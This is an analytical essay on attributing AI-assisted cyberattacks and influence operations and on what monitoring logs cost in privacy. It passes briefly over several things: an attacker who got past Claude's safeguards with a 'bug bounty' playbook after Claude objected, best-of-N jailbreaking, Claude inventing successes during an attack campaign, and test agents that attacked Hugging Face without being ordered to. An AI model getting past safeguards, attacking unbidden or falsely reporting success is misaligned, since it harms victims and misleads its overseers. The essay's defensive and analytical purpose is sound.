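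The model also distinguishes the adversary operator, who carries out the attack, from the adversary customer, who benefits from it, though they may be the same person. Infrastructure may belong to the adversary or to an intermediary who knows nothing about the attack, such as the owner of a stolen API key. A victim of one event can become infrastructure in the next, as happened to the company whose key the ShinyHunters affiliates stole.

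Rid and Buchanan warn that the Diamond Model's mathematics may imply more precision than the evidence allows. Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave "confidence" undefined, so an analyst could assign a confidence of 0.8 without any method for reaching that number. The model helps analysts organise evidence and find gaps, but it doesn't determine how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

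### A forged resemblance

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its file-erasing component resembled malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. This was weak evidence, but Olympic Destroyer also had the same "Rich header" as a Lazarus file. Microsoft's build tools write this header into a program to record which tools made it and how many components each one produced, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. The identical header suggested that the same people had built both programs.

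According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible. But the motive and some of the methods didn't fit, so they checked the header against the program's code. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old set of programming tools, but the program referred to a library that didn't exist when those tools came out and contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus file as a false flag, a clue planted to incriminate someone else. Kaspersky also found a version apparently built just after the attack, whose header looked genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

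Kaspersky exposed the forgery in the Olympics hack within a month, so the case doesn't support the strong conclusion its researcher Vitaly Kamluk gave reporters: "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018). Finding the culprit took longer. Kaspersky left the question open, though it noted that the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had used some of the same methods. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, according to the references in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

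Agents could make this kind of forgery easier, because an operator can give a model another group's malware and ask for a close imitation. The victim would see only the finished program. The AI developer's log would also contain the original sample and the request to copy it, unless the operator did that step elsewhere.

### Testing three explanations

Suppose somebody uses a web-design studio's API key to attack a ministry that drafts sanctions against country X. An investigator considers three explanations: somebody at the studio did it for money, a criminal stole the key, or X's intelligence service stole it. Before examining the traces, the investigator gives these explanations probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. The table gives invented probabilities of seeing each trace under each explanation.

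| Trace in the log | Studio | Criminal thief | Country X | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The agents use a public attack framework | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Human messages arrive during office hours in X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Weakly, and easy to fake |
| The attack comes from a new address while the studio's normal work continues from its usual one | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Strongly, between the studio and a thief |
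| The agents ignore card numbers and collect emails about sanctions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | Strongly, between X and the others |
| The malware resembles that of a group linked to X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Somewhat, if genuine |

Multiplying the chances in each column by the starting probability, and scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives about 86% for country X, 14% for a criminal thief and less than 1% for the studio.

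The office hours and the malware are both easy to fake, and somebody who faked one might well fake the other. If the investigator ignores both, the probability falls to 59% for country X, rises to 38% for a criminal thief, and is still only about 3% for the studio. The evidence that somebody stole the key is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who stole it.

The list of explanations may also be incomplete. A shipping company trying to evade the sanctions could have hired a hacker, which would explain the interest in sanctions emails just as well. No calculation can identify an explanation missing from the list. For serious cases, Rid and Buchanan suggest having a separate team repeat the whole analysis.

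### Stating confidence

Rid and Buchanan advise governments and companies to use words of estimative probability, which express how likely a judgement is to be true. In American intelligence reports, for instance, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

In the example, a careful investigator would say with high confidence that a thief used the studio's key. The investigator could also say that country X was likely involved, but with low confidence, because that judgement depends mostly on one trace that has another plausible explanation.

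Evidence can be "consistent with state espionage" without favoring that explanation. The public attack framework is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't support any of them over the others.

"No evidence of state direction" is also easy to misread as strong evidence against a state sponsor. Suppose there's a 50% chance that an operation has a sponsor, and that one sponsored operation in five leaves a trace of the sponsor in the developer's logs. Finding no trace would lower the probability of a sponsor only to 44%. Whoever benefits from an operation isn't necessarily its sponsor, either. The fake news from GTG-54006, the lone operator in Bangladesh, favoured the Awami League, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded it.

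### What a developer's logs add

The plans, drafts and instructions in a developer's logs can contain personal details that the account records lack. Operators in three Iranian influence operations hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their locations, employers and jobs in conversations with Claude. Their documents carried official branding, and Anthropic used public sources to corroborate the identities of the people involved.

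Drafts can connect a session to events outside the platform. In another case, Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. The match links the session to the outlet, though it doesn't show who ordered the article. The log may also contain attempts to hide the work's origin. Some operators asked Claude to remove metadata and codenames from documents before delivering them, so the developer had a record of what the operators wanted to conceal.

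Operators' mistakes can also help identify them. Rid and Buchanan describe how the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post containing his real name. Agents create more opportunities for such mistakes because they read files and send the contents to the model, so a person's name in a folder path can reach the log without the operator typing it.

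None of these details is reliable on its own. An operator can invent an employer, and a name in a session may belong to a victim or to a job applicant whose résumé somebody pasted in. The investigator needs confirmation from a source that the operator doesn't control.

### Clues that agents weaken

Investigators have often narrowed the list of suspects by considering how much skill an attack required. Rid and Buchanan's main example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably had to test the attack on the same type of centrifuge, which few governments could have done.

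Agents make skill a poorer clue to who is behind an operation. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal". A hacktivist, a set of criminals and a suspected state espionage actor had each run campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Guru and colleagues had already found that the median account among the 832 banned accounts used 16 attack techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-resourced group five years before.

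Anthropic's September cases show that skill alone is no longer enough to infer that a state is behind a campaign. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often amateurs run such campaigns. Requirements that a model can't meet, such as access to a centrifuge, are still good evidence of a state.

Writing style is also a weaker clue to the operator's identity when a model does the writing. In 2014, Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers had written the Careto malware, partly because it contained slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. When a model writes the code and the phishing emails, much of the style comes from the model, so two unrelated operators may produce similar work. Typing errors in common commands, which Rid and Buchanan treat as a rough sign of inexperience, also disappear when an agent types the commands.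 The developer can still examine the style of the operator's prompts, although the operator can disguise it by translating or rewriting them.

Working hours used to be a popular clue to who was behind an attack, although they were always easy to fake. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, it cited a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. The hackers' systems stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime. Agents can work while their operators are away, as GTG-10007's did when collecting material, so a developer should look at the times of messages that a person probably wrote. In GTG-1002's campaign, for example, the times of the human approvals would be better evidence of the operators' working day than the times of the automated requests between them.

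## How well published attributions hold up

AI developers have publicly blamed governments, companies and individuals for operations on their platforms. Readers can test each attribution by asking what evidence the investigators showed, whom they named, how sure they were, and who outside the company confirmed it.

| Case | Who the investigators named | How they put it | Published outside support |
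|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | "High confidence" | None |
| GTG-20006 | A Russian speaker, linked to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard | "Consistent with public reporting" | Microsoft described one of the methods |
| GTG-10007 | Two unnamed students in Hunan | "Identified", with no confidence level | None |
| Central African network | A coordinator for a Russian influence group | "We assess" | An outside project confirmed identities |
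| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | The three companies | "High confidence" | Unnamed industry partners, in some cases |
| Korean-language malware accounts | Nobody | "Not able to independently make an attribution" | Overlap with a security firm's report |
| Chinese-language phishing accounts | Groups that two security firms already tracked | "Overlapped with public reporting" | Both firms' reports |
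| Breaches of Mexican government systems | Nobody | Probably no foreign government | Several security firms |

### The dispute over GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic announced "high confidence that the threat actor was a Chinese state-sponsored group", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic's full report repeats the attribution without explaining how the company reached it. It describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions signs that the attackers handed their access to other teams after the first break-ins. Those details suggest that an organisation was responsible, but don't indicate its country.

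The report also names no victims and lists no indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. A company couldn't search its own records for these indicators to check whether it was one of the roughly 30 targets unless Anthropic had contacted it privately.

Security researchers quickly objected to Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by the news site CyberScoop, wrote that "the report has no indicators of compromise" and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he says its practical effect on defenders is "likely" zero. According to The Stack, a consultant called Kostas T said that Anthropic hadn't provided a single indicator "or attribution hint", and described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt" in heise online's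 *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Only some of this criticism bears on the attribution. A Chinese state group could use old techniques as easily as new ones, and a company can profit from an accurate report. The missing evidence is a more serious problem because outsiders can't test the attribution without it, though this doesn't make the attribution wrong. Anthropic did share information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some of them may have checked the attribution privately.

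Other researchers doubted that agents could complete a multi-step attack without human input, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. That doubt is out of date as a general claim, because OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering it. Claude may still have done less of the work in the 2025 campaign than Anthropic estimated, and outsiders can't check the estimate because only Anthropic has the full logs.

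Anthropic corrected one detail of its announcement, changing the stated speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could doubt the first figure, but they had no data to correct it.

A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. The denial was general, but Anthropic had published no specific evidence for the ministry to address.

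The wording has since become more cautious. MITRE describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor, a label that could also cover a contractor or a group acting on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". The company may not have meant to soften its claim, but the weaker wording fits the public evidence better.

### A Russian group and two students

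Anthropic put its account of GTG-20006 under the heading "Russian espionage" but worded the attribution more cautiously: "Our attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard." Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic doesn't say outright that GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, and it doesn't identify the reporting.

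The evidence of a Russian interest is good. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also spent several days reverse-engineering stolen software from a drone's vision system, and tried to read the WhatsApp messages of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. But these targets would interest Russia's military intelligence service as much as they would interest the SVR, so they can't show which agency was responsible.

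Microsoft's research supports a different part of the account, the attacks on hotel wifi. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, then redirected guests to servers that offered them malware. According to Anthropic, Microsoft described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Two companies with separate records had therefore seen the same unusual method, which is good evidence that the attacks took place. Anthropic doesn't say that Microsoft identified the attackers.

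Anthropic also published the names of the group's malware and a set of indicators. A security firm with its own records on Midnight Blizzard could compare them with what Anthropic published, which nobody could do for GTG-1002.

Anthropic attributed GTG-10007 to individuals. It says the operators were "likely" living in Changsha and that two of them "were identified" as undergraduates, but it doesn't say how it determined this. The details read like the contents of a CV, such as the security companies where one student had interned (Sangfor) and was interviewing (QiAnXin), and a CV could belong to someone other than the account's user.

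Anthropic withheld the students' names, which seems right given how much harm naming the wrong person could do. It also published no indicators for the group and mentioned no outside confirmation, so readers have no evidence they can check.

The company calls the work a "sustained espionage operation" and says that some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name a sponsor. It also found that although the group's automated workflows covered targets around the world, its operators concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. That focus doesn't fit easily with foreign espionage. The students might have been practising, looking for money or working for somebody with domestic interests.

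News coverage can make such findings sound more certain. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates who "ran" an automated exploit foundry. Anthropic said only that two of the operators were undergraduates, not that they were in charge.

### The Central African network

Of Anthropic's attributions in the table, the one for the Central African network has the best outside support. INPACT's All Eyes On Wagner project supplied the original tip and, according to Anthropic, independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The project had also investigated Radio Lengo Songo, the station that broadcast much of the propaganda. It found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017.

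This evidence came from outside Claude's logs, so a mistake in reading the logs couldn't have affected it. But it wasn't a blind test, because the project that confirmed the identities had also started the investigation, and its tip may have told Anthropic whom to look for.

The confirmation covers only part of the attribution. Anthropic judged that the account's user was the local media coordinator for Politology, a branch of Wagner that runs influence operations. It then relied on an unsourced assessment that the SVR took control of Politology in late 2023. Anthropic presents the user's role as a judgement but states as fact that the Russian state directed the operation. If the assessment about the SVR is wrong, Anthropic could have misidentified the sponsor even if it identified the user correctly.

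Anthropic is sometimes much more cautious about identifying sponsors. One actor used Claude to recruit people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur armed units. Anthropic had only "low confidence" that this actor was a contractor for Chinese state security.

In another case, Anthropic had high confidence that an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator's standing instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients. A consultant hoping for a contract could also address unsolicited work to those officials, so the instructions alone wouldn't prove the link. Anthropic hasn't published the instruction file or explained how much weight it gave to other evidence.

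### Naming the laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence. It relied on internet addresses, the servers involved and request metadata (the information that accompanies a prompt). The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata fields it used or what counted as a match.

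A match with one employee might mean only that the employee was running a private project or that someone else was using the employee's name. But private projects rarely involve millions of exchanges, so the scale makes a company effort more likely.

Anthropic compared the timing of the campaign it attributes to MiniMax with MiniMax's public product roadmap. This could be strong evidence if the traffic matched several unusual dates, but Anthropic hasn't published the dates of the requests, so outsiders can't check. Anthropic also reports that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is good evidence of distillation, but it doesn't help much to identify the laboratory, because any laboratory copying Claude would want the newest model.

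Anthropic had some help from industry partners that saw the same actors on their own platforms. It doesn't name the partners or say which of the three attributions they supported. Their logs would be a separate source of evidence, but their conclusions might not be fully independent. For example, if Anthropic gave a partner a list of suspicious addresses and the partner found them in its logs, that would confirm that the same proxy network was active on both platforms, but not necessarily who was paying for it.

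In September 2026, three American federal agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, followed with a similar accusation. They alleged that Chinese AI companies were making a "systematic" effort to distil American models, CyberScoop reported. The agencies may have had intelligence that no developer has. But Anthropic had been sharing indicators with the authorities, so the agencies' statement may rest partly on the same logs.

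Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is known to have given a substantive reply to Anthropic's later allegations about relayed requests, so outsiders have no other explanation to compare with Anthropic's.

### Two overlaps in OpenAI's cases

OpenAI drew a more limited conclusion about who was responsible in a case that many readers would have been tempted to blame on North Korea. Its report on Korean-language malware, *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes a cluster of accounts that worked on stealing browser passwords, controlling infected machines and writing phishing emails about cryptocurrency. The activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions reported by the security company Trellix. The accounts' language, working hours and subjects also fitted what researchers know about North Korean hackers.

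Even so, OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". This caution was justified, because the accounts were active at hours that fit both UTC+8, which covers China, and UTC+9, which both Koreas use. The hours therefore don't distinguish North Koreans from South Koreans. Korean-speaking criminals also have reason to be interested in cryptocurrency. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in the Trellix campaign, and such evidence would have been a more direct connection.

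The other case had a much more specific link. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), on phishing and scripting, connects accounts to groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the operators worked on also resembled malware that both firms had described.

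A shared email address is far better evidence than a shared language, because two strangers rarely control the same mailbox. The address also appears in two independent places, OpenAI's registration records and the phishing victims' inboxes. The match can still mislead, because a phisher can forge a sender's address or use a stolen mailbox. OpenAI also used the word "reportedly", which shows that it relied on someone else to link the address to the phishing.

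Even a perfect match would connect the account only to the phishing campaign, not to a government. As evidence of a government link, OpenAI cited the use of Chinese and targets such as Taiwan's semiconductor industry and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. It described these as "hallmarks consistent with" operations that serve Chinese intelligence requirements. That description could also fit a contractor or a freelancer who sells to the state.

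### Reconstructing the breaches in Mexico

Researchers outside the AI companies discovered the most thoroughly checked case. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was searching the internet for traces of recent attacks when it found an attacker's files, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into Mexico's federal tax authority and several other public bodies, starting in December 2025. Gambit put the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

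Gambit could see in the files much of what a developer would find in its own logs. The attacker claimed to be looking for a bug bounty but also told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude objected that honest bug hunters need to document their actions. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past Claude's safeguards. Anyone reading that exchange has good reason to doubt the bug bounty story, even without Anthropic's interpretation.

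Gambit had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since it announced $61 million in funding the same day. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI also banned accounts the attacker had used. So an outsider's files and the developers' own records pointed to the same activity, which makes a fabrication very unlikely.

Other security firms then examined the evidence:

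| Firm | What it examined | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis Security | Files from an attacker's server, including Claude logs | Activity from 27 December 2025, and samples of stolen civil records |
| Trend Micro | An exposed control server that it found during its own investigation | Six compromised government bodies by 4 January 2026 |
| Dragos | More than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts | A failed attempt to reach a water utility's industrial systems |

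Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* is the clearest independent check. The company was already tracking the attacker under its own label, and used published indicators to confirm that both investigations concerned the same group. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is less independent, because Gambit had asked Dragos for help. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes the same kind of exposed material as Gambit. If the firms read copies of the same files, their agreement shows that they read them correctly, but the files could still contain false claims.

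Some of those claims are still disputed. Gambit listed the national electoral institute among the victims, but the institute said it had found no breaches in recent months. The state government of Jalisco also denied a breach. Claude had invented successes during the GTG-1002 campaign, so a break-in recorded in a session log isn't enough to refute either denial. Stolen records are better evidence, if the victim or someone else can confirm they are genuine.

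The firms also disagree about OpenAI's part in the attack. OpenAI said its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Gambit said ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks, and Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written structured reports. All three accounts could be right if OpenAI was referring only to requests it recognised as harmful.

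None of these firms has publicly identified the attacker. Gambit's researchers doubted that a foreign government was involved, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracked. Trend Micro concluded that the operators spoke Spanish. Oasis refers to a single attacker, but no one can tell from a set of conversations how many people were typing. The investigators had the attacker's prompts, tools and server, but not the sign-up and payment records, which Anthropic and OpenAI hold.

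Later campaigns showed that overlaps are hard to interpret. Trend Micro found a second group attacking Brazilian financial companies with many of the same tools and methods. It treated the groups as separate mainly because the second one's scripts and programs contained Portuguese. Agents make that clue less reliable, since a Spanish speaker can ask an agent to write scripts in Portuguese.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a campaign in Mexico between February and June 2026, along with attacks in Brazil. It found that the two sets of attackers used some of the same relay servers, but it tracks them separately. Its list of internet addresses for the Mexican campaign includes that of the server Oasis analysed. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so the match isn't conclusive, but anybody can compare the two published lists.

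High stated confidence is of little use if the claim is vague. CloudSEK, another security company, noted that Gambit hadn't attributed the breaches to a group called Mexican Mafia, then expressed "high confidence" that the actor in its own investigation was "following the same footsteps". That phrase could mean the two were the same people, or that one had copied the other.

### What outsiders have been able to check

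Outsiders have mostly checked evidence found outside the developer's systems, such as attack scripts, exposed servers, stolen files and phishing messages. A developer can make this easier by publishing indicators. For example, in the case of the French agency LKM Company, Anthropic released an identifier shared by the fake news sites' hosting. It also reported that the sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Outsiders can use the identifier to test whether the sites are linked to each other, but the connection to LKM still depends largely on Anthropic's account.

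Earlier investigations can also support an attribution. Anthropic linked one surveillance account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a company that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023 from a leaked brochure. The brochure closely matched what the account was being used to build. The match supports Anthropic's description of the product more than its conclusion about who controlled the account, since a competitor could build something similar.

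Readers have to take the developer's word for request metadata, links between accounts, matches with individual employees, and any estimate of how much of an attack the model carried out. These records may be accurate, and they are often the developer's best evidence, but no outsider has publicly reported checking the logs behind the attributions in the table. Anthropic's word is therefore the only public basis for attributing GTG-1002 to the Chinese state.

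## What monitoring costs in privacy

A developer that wants to link sessions and accounts has to keep everyone's records longer, collect more identity data and have software read more of what customers write. Nearly all of this data concerns innocent people. In the earlier example of a million users, 100 were malicious, so a full log would also hold the work of the other 999,900. Some of that work is very private, since people ask models about illnesses and debts, and companies give agents their contracts and source code.

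Keeping logs longer helps most against a patient attacker. Suppose someone asks for one part of a six-part attack every 12 days. A 30-day log never contains more than three parts. A one-year log would contain all six, but it would also hold about twelve times as much of everyone else's writing.

Detecting other attacks requires much less storage. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A developer that deletes each attempt before the next one arrives can't see the pattern, but a few days of logs would probably reveal it.

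### Who keeps what, and for how long

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states how long the company keeps conversations from its consumer plans. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, the company may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its safety systems flag a conversation as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The same two limits apply to flagged conversations on its commercial plans.

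These extensions depend on automatic flags, so false alarms reduce users' privacy as well as their access. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of a million harmless conversations, Anthropic could keep 5,000 of them for two years.

Human reviewers had a larger role under Google's consumer terms in 2025. They read a sample of conversations with the Gemini app, and Google could keep the conversations they reviewed for up to three years, separated from the user's account.

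Business customers can choose among several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Text kept by default | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most capable models | 30 days | Up to two years, and approved reviewers may read it |
| Anthropic, older no-retention contract for other models | None | Up to two years |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own storage | The customer's staff review it |
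| OpenAI, standard API terms | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, no retention with Private Safety Processing | Selected exchanges, in the customer's own storage | OpenAI sees only the category and severity |
| Google, paid Gemini API in 2025 | 55 days | Authorised employees may assess it |

"Zero data retention" contracts have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company can keep flagged text even under such a contract, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires companies to report them.

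OpenAI can also withdraw no-retention terms from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. In one version, the text goes into encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. In a stricter version, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag and have people read them. This limits the most intrusive monitoring to customers OpenAI has a reason to examine, which spares most innocent people. The drawback is that the notice alerts the customer, who may be the suspect.

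### The argument over 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to let it keep their exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read these exchanges. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

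Many customers still objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Willing's headline overstates the change, because in December Anthropic still required 30 days of data retention for customers who were outside that system and had no special permission.

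OpenAI started introducing its own system, Private Safety Processing, on 22 September. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, when a classifier refers an exchange or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the text and stores it in the customer's cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copy. Because of the sampling rule, some exchanges are stored even though they didn't look suspicious.

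*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between hiding text from a developer's employees and hiding it from the developer's software. Both companies promise the first, but software that looks for misuse has to decrypt and read the text somewhere. In August, the article criticized both companies for not explaining how this would work or publishing an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical paper and an implementation guide, which answer part of that criticism.

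Stored text can also end up in court. In 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with no-retention contracts, since it had never stored their text.

Attribution is harder when customers hold the logs. If an operator like GTG-50029 rotates stolen keys from five companies, each company's staff can read only their own part of the campaign. The developer's software might connect the five parts, but the developer would need all five companies to cooperate before a person could read them together.

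### The hidden marker in Claude Code

A developer can also collect new information from the customer's computer, and in 2026 Anthropic did this without telling its customers. Claude Code puts a line with the current date into the system prompt. Version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, could alter that line to carry a hidden signal about the user's connection, and the release notes didn't mention the change.

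*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) traces the mechanism in the code. The program first read the setting that determines where it sends requests. If requests went straight to Anthropic, it did not change the date line. If they went anywhere else, such as a company's gateway or a reseller, it compared the destination with lists of 147 domains and 11 keywords. The domains included large Chinese companies such as Baidu and services that appeared to resell Claude. The keywords included "deepseek" and "moonshot". The program also checked whether the computer used one of the two time zone settings for mainland China.

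It then changed the punctuation in a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30":

| Result of the check | Change to the line |
|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary apostrophe |
| Listed domain only | A second kind of apostrophe |
| Keyword only | A third kind |
| Listed domain and keyword | A fourth kind |
| Chinese time zone | Slashes in the date instead of hyphens |

Four versions of the apostrophe and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information. One combination was the ordinary line, so a customer outside China who used an unlisted gateway was not marked.

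Schmalbach found no test for a VPN, although some reports described the marker as a check for proxies. Schmalbach also didn't capture any network traffic, and a reseller could have removed the marker before forwarding the prompt.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to a Reddit user called LegitMichel777, while Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) credits an independent developer called Thereallo. Anthropic had lightly scrambled the two lists so that a simple text search wouldn't find them, but anyone who examined the code could unscramble them.

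Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker, and would do so in the next day's release. Alibaba banned Claude Code over the affair. Malwarebytes reported that Anthropic had not published a detailed explanation by 7 July. The code had shipped in April, so American restrictions on foreign access in June can't have prompted the marker, though Malwarebytes suggested they might have.

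The security case for the marker is fairly good. A reseller hides its customers' network addresses but has to forward their prompts, so a signal inside the prompt can still get through. Anthropic was also dealing with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at the time.

The domain check is easier to defend than the time zone check. A request that passes through a known reseller is direct evidence of resale. A Chinese time zone shows only how the computer is set, and hundreds of millions of people share that setting. Because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, the setting was some evidence of a breach of its terms, but it was very weak evidence of distillation. Requests from an employee visiting Shanghai who used an ordinary company gateway would have carried the same mark as requests from a distiller there. Without the time zone check, Anthropic would not have marked such people, but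 it would have missed some resellers whose domains it didn't know. Without figures from Anthropic, outsiders can't tell how many resellers the marker caught or how many honest users it marked.

The objection to secrecy is stronger. LegitMichel777 called the covert transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust" and pointed out that Claude Code can read files and run commands, so users need to know what it sends. Secrecy had some value, because a reseller that knows about a marker can remove it. But secrets in software that runs on customers' computers rarely last, and outsiders found this one in about three months. Schmalbach suggested that Anthropic could have disclosed that prompts may include routing metadata. Anthropic could have done this without publishing the list of domains, and would probably have lost little, since LegitMichel777 thought skilled attackers could already bypass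 the check easily.

### Learning from logs without reading them

In 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises conversations in bulk. A language model writes a short description of each conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model names each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, then checks for any remaining private details. Staff see descriptions of groups instead of individual conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that was producing spam for search engines.

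Clio's minimum group size protects someone with a rare illness, because a group of one would describe that person, but it also protects an attacker with a rare target. Clio could reveal a distillation campaign with thousands of accounts, but an intrusion run from three accounts would fall below the minimum or disappear into a broad group such as "network administration". The minimum can also fail to protect privacy, because somebody who planted enough similar conversations could push a group containing one real person over the threshold.

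In 2025, Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google proposed Urania, a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ in one record, and let M be the program that summarises them. For every set S of possible summaries,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can affect the output, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. This is a much stronger guarantee than a minimum group size, but it makes the output useless for finding a lone attacker because it hides the effect of any single conversation. These methods can show a developer which kinds of abuse are common, but finding a particular operator requires records linked to particular accounts.

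Features like Magnet's inventory of components can provide such records without the text. A developer could also replace each server address in a conversation with a code from a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same address, and then look for accounts that share codes. The function needs a secret key because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and without a key anyone could hash them all to find which address matches a code. Embeddings can also reveal the original text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings.

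Two developers may also want to find the accounts they have in common without exchanging customer lists. Private set intersection does this. Suppose company A has a payment card number x and company B has a card number y. They agree on a large prime number and a hash function H, and do all the arithmetic modulo that prime. A chooses a secret number a, and B chooses a secret number b. Then:

1. A sends H(x)ᵃ to B, which raises it to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ.
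2. B sends H(y)ᵇ to A, which raises it to the power a and gets H(y)ᵃᵇ.
3. A compares the two results, which are equal if x and y are the same number.

Neither company can practically work out the other's unmatched numbers from what it receives. But a dishonest company could fill its list with guesses and learn which ones match. The method also finds only exact matches. OpenAI already receives information from security partners to prevent fraud and abuse, according to its European privacy policy, though the policy doesn't describe the method.

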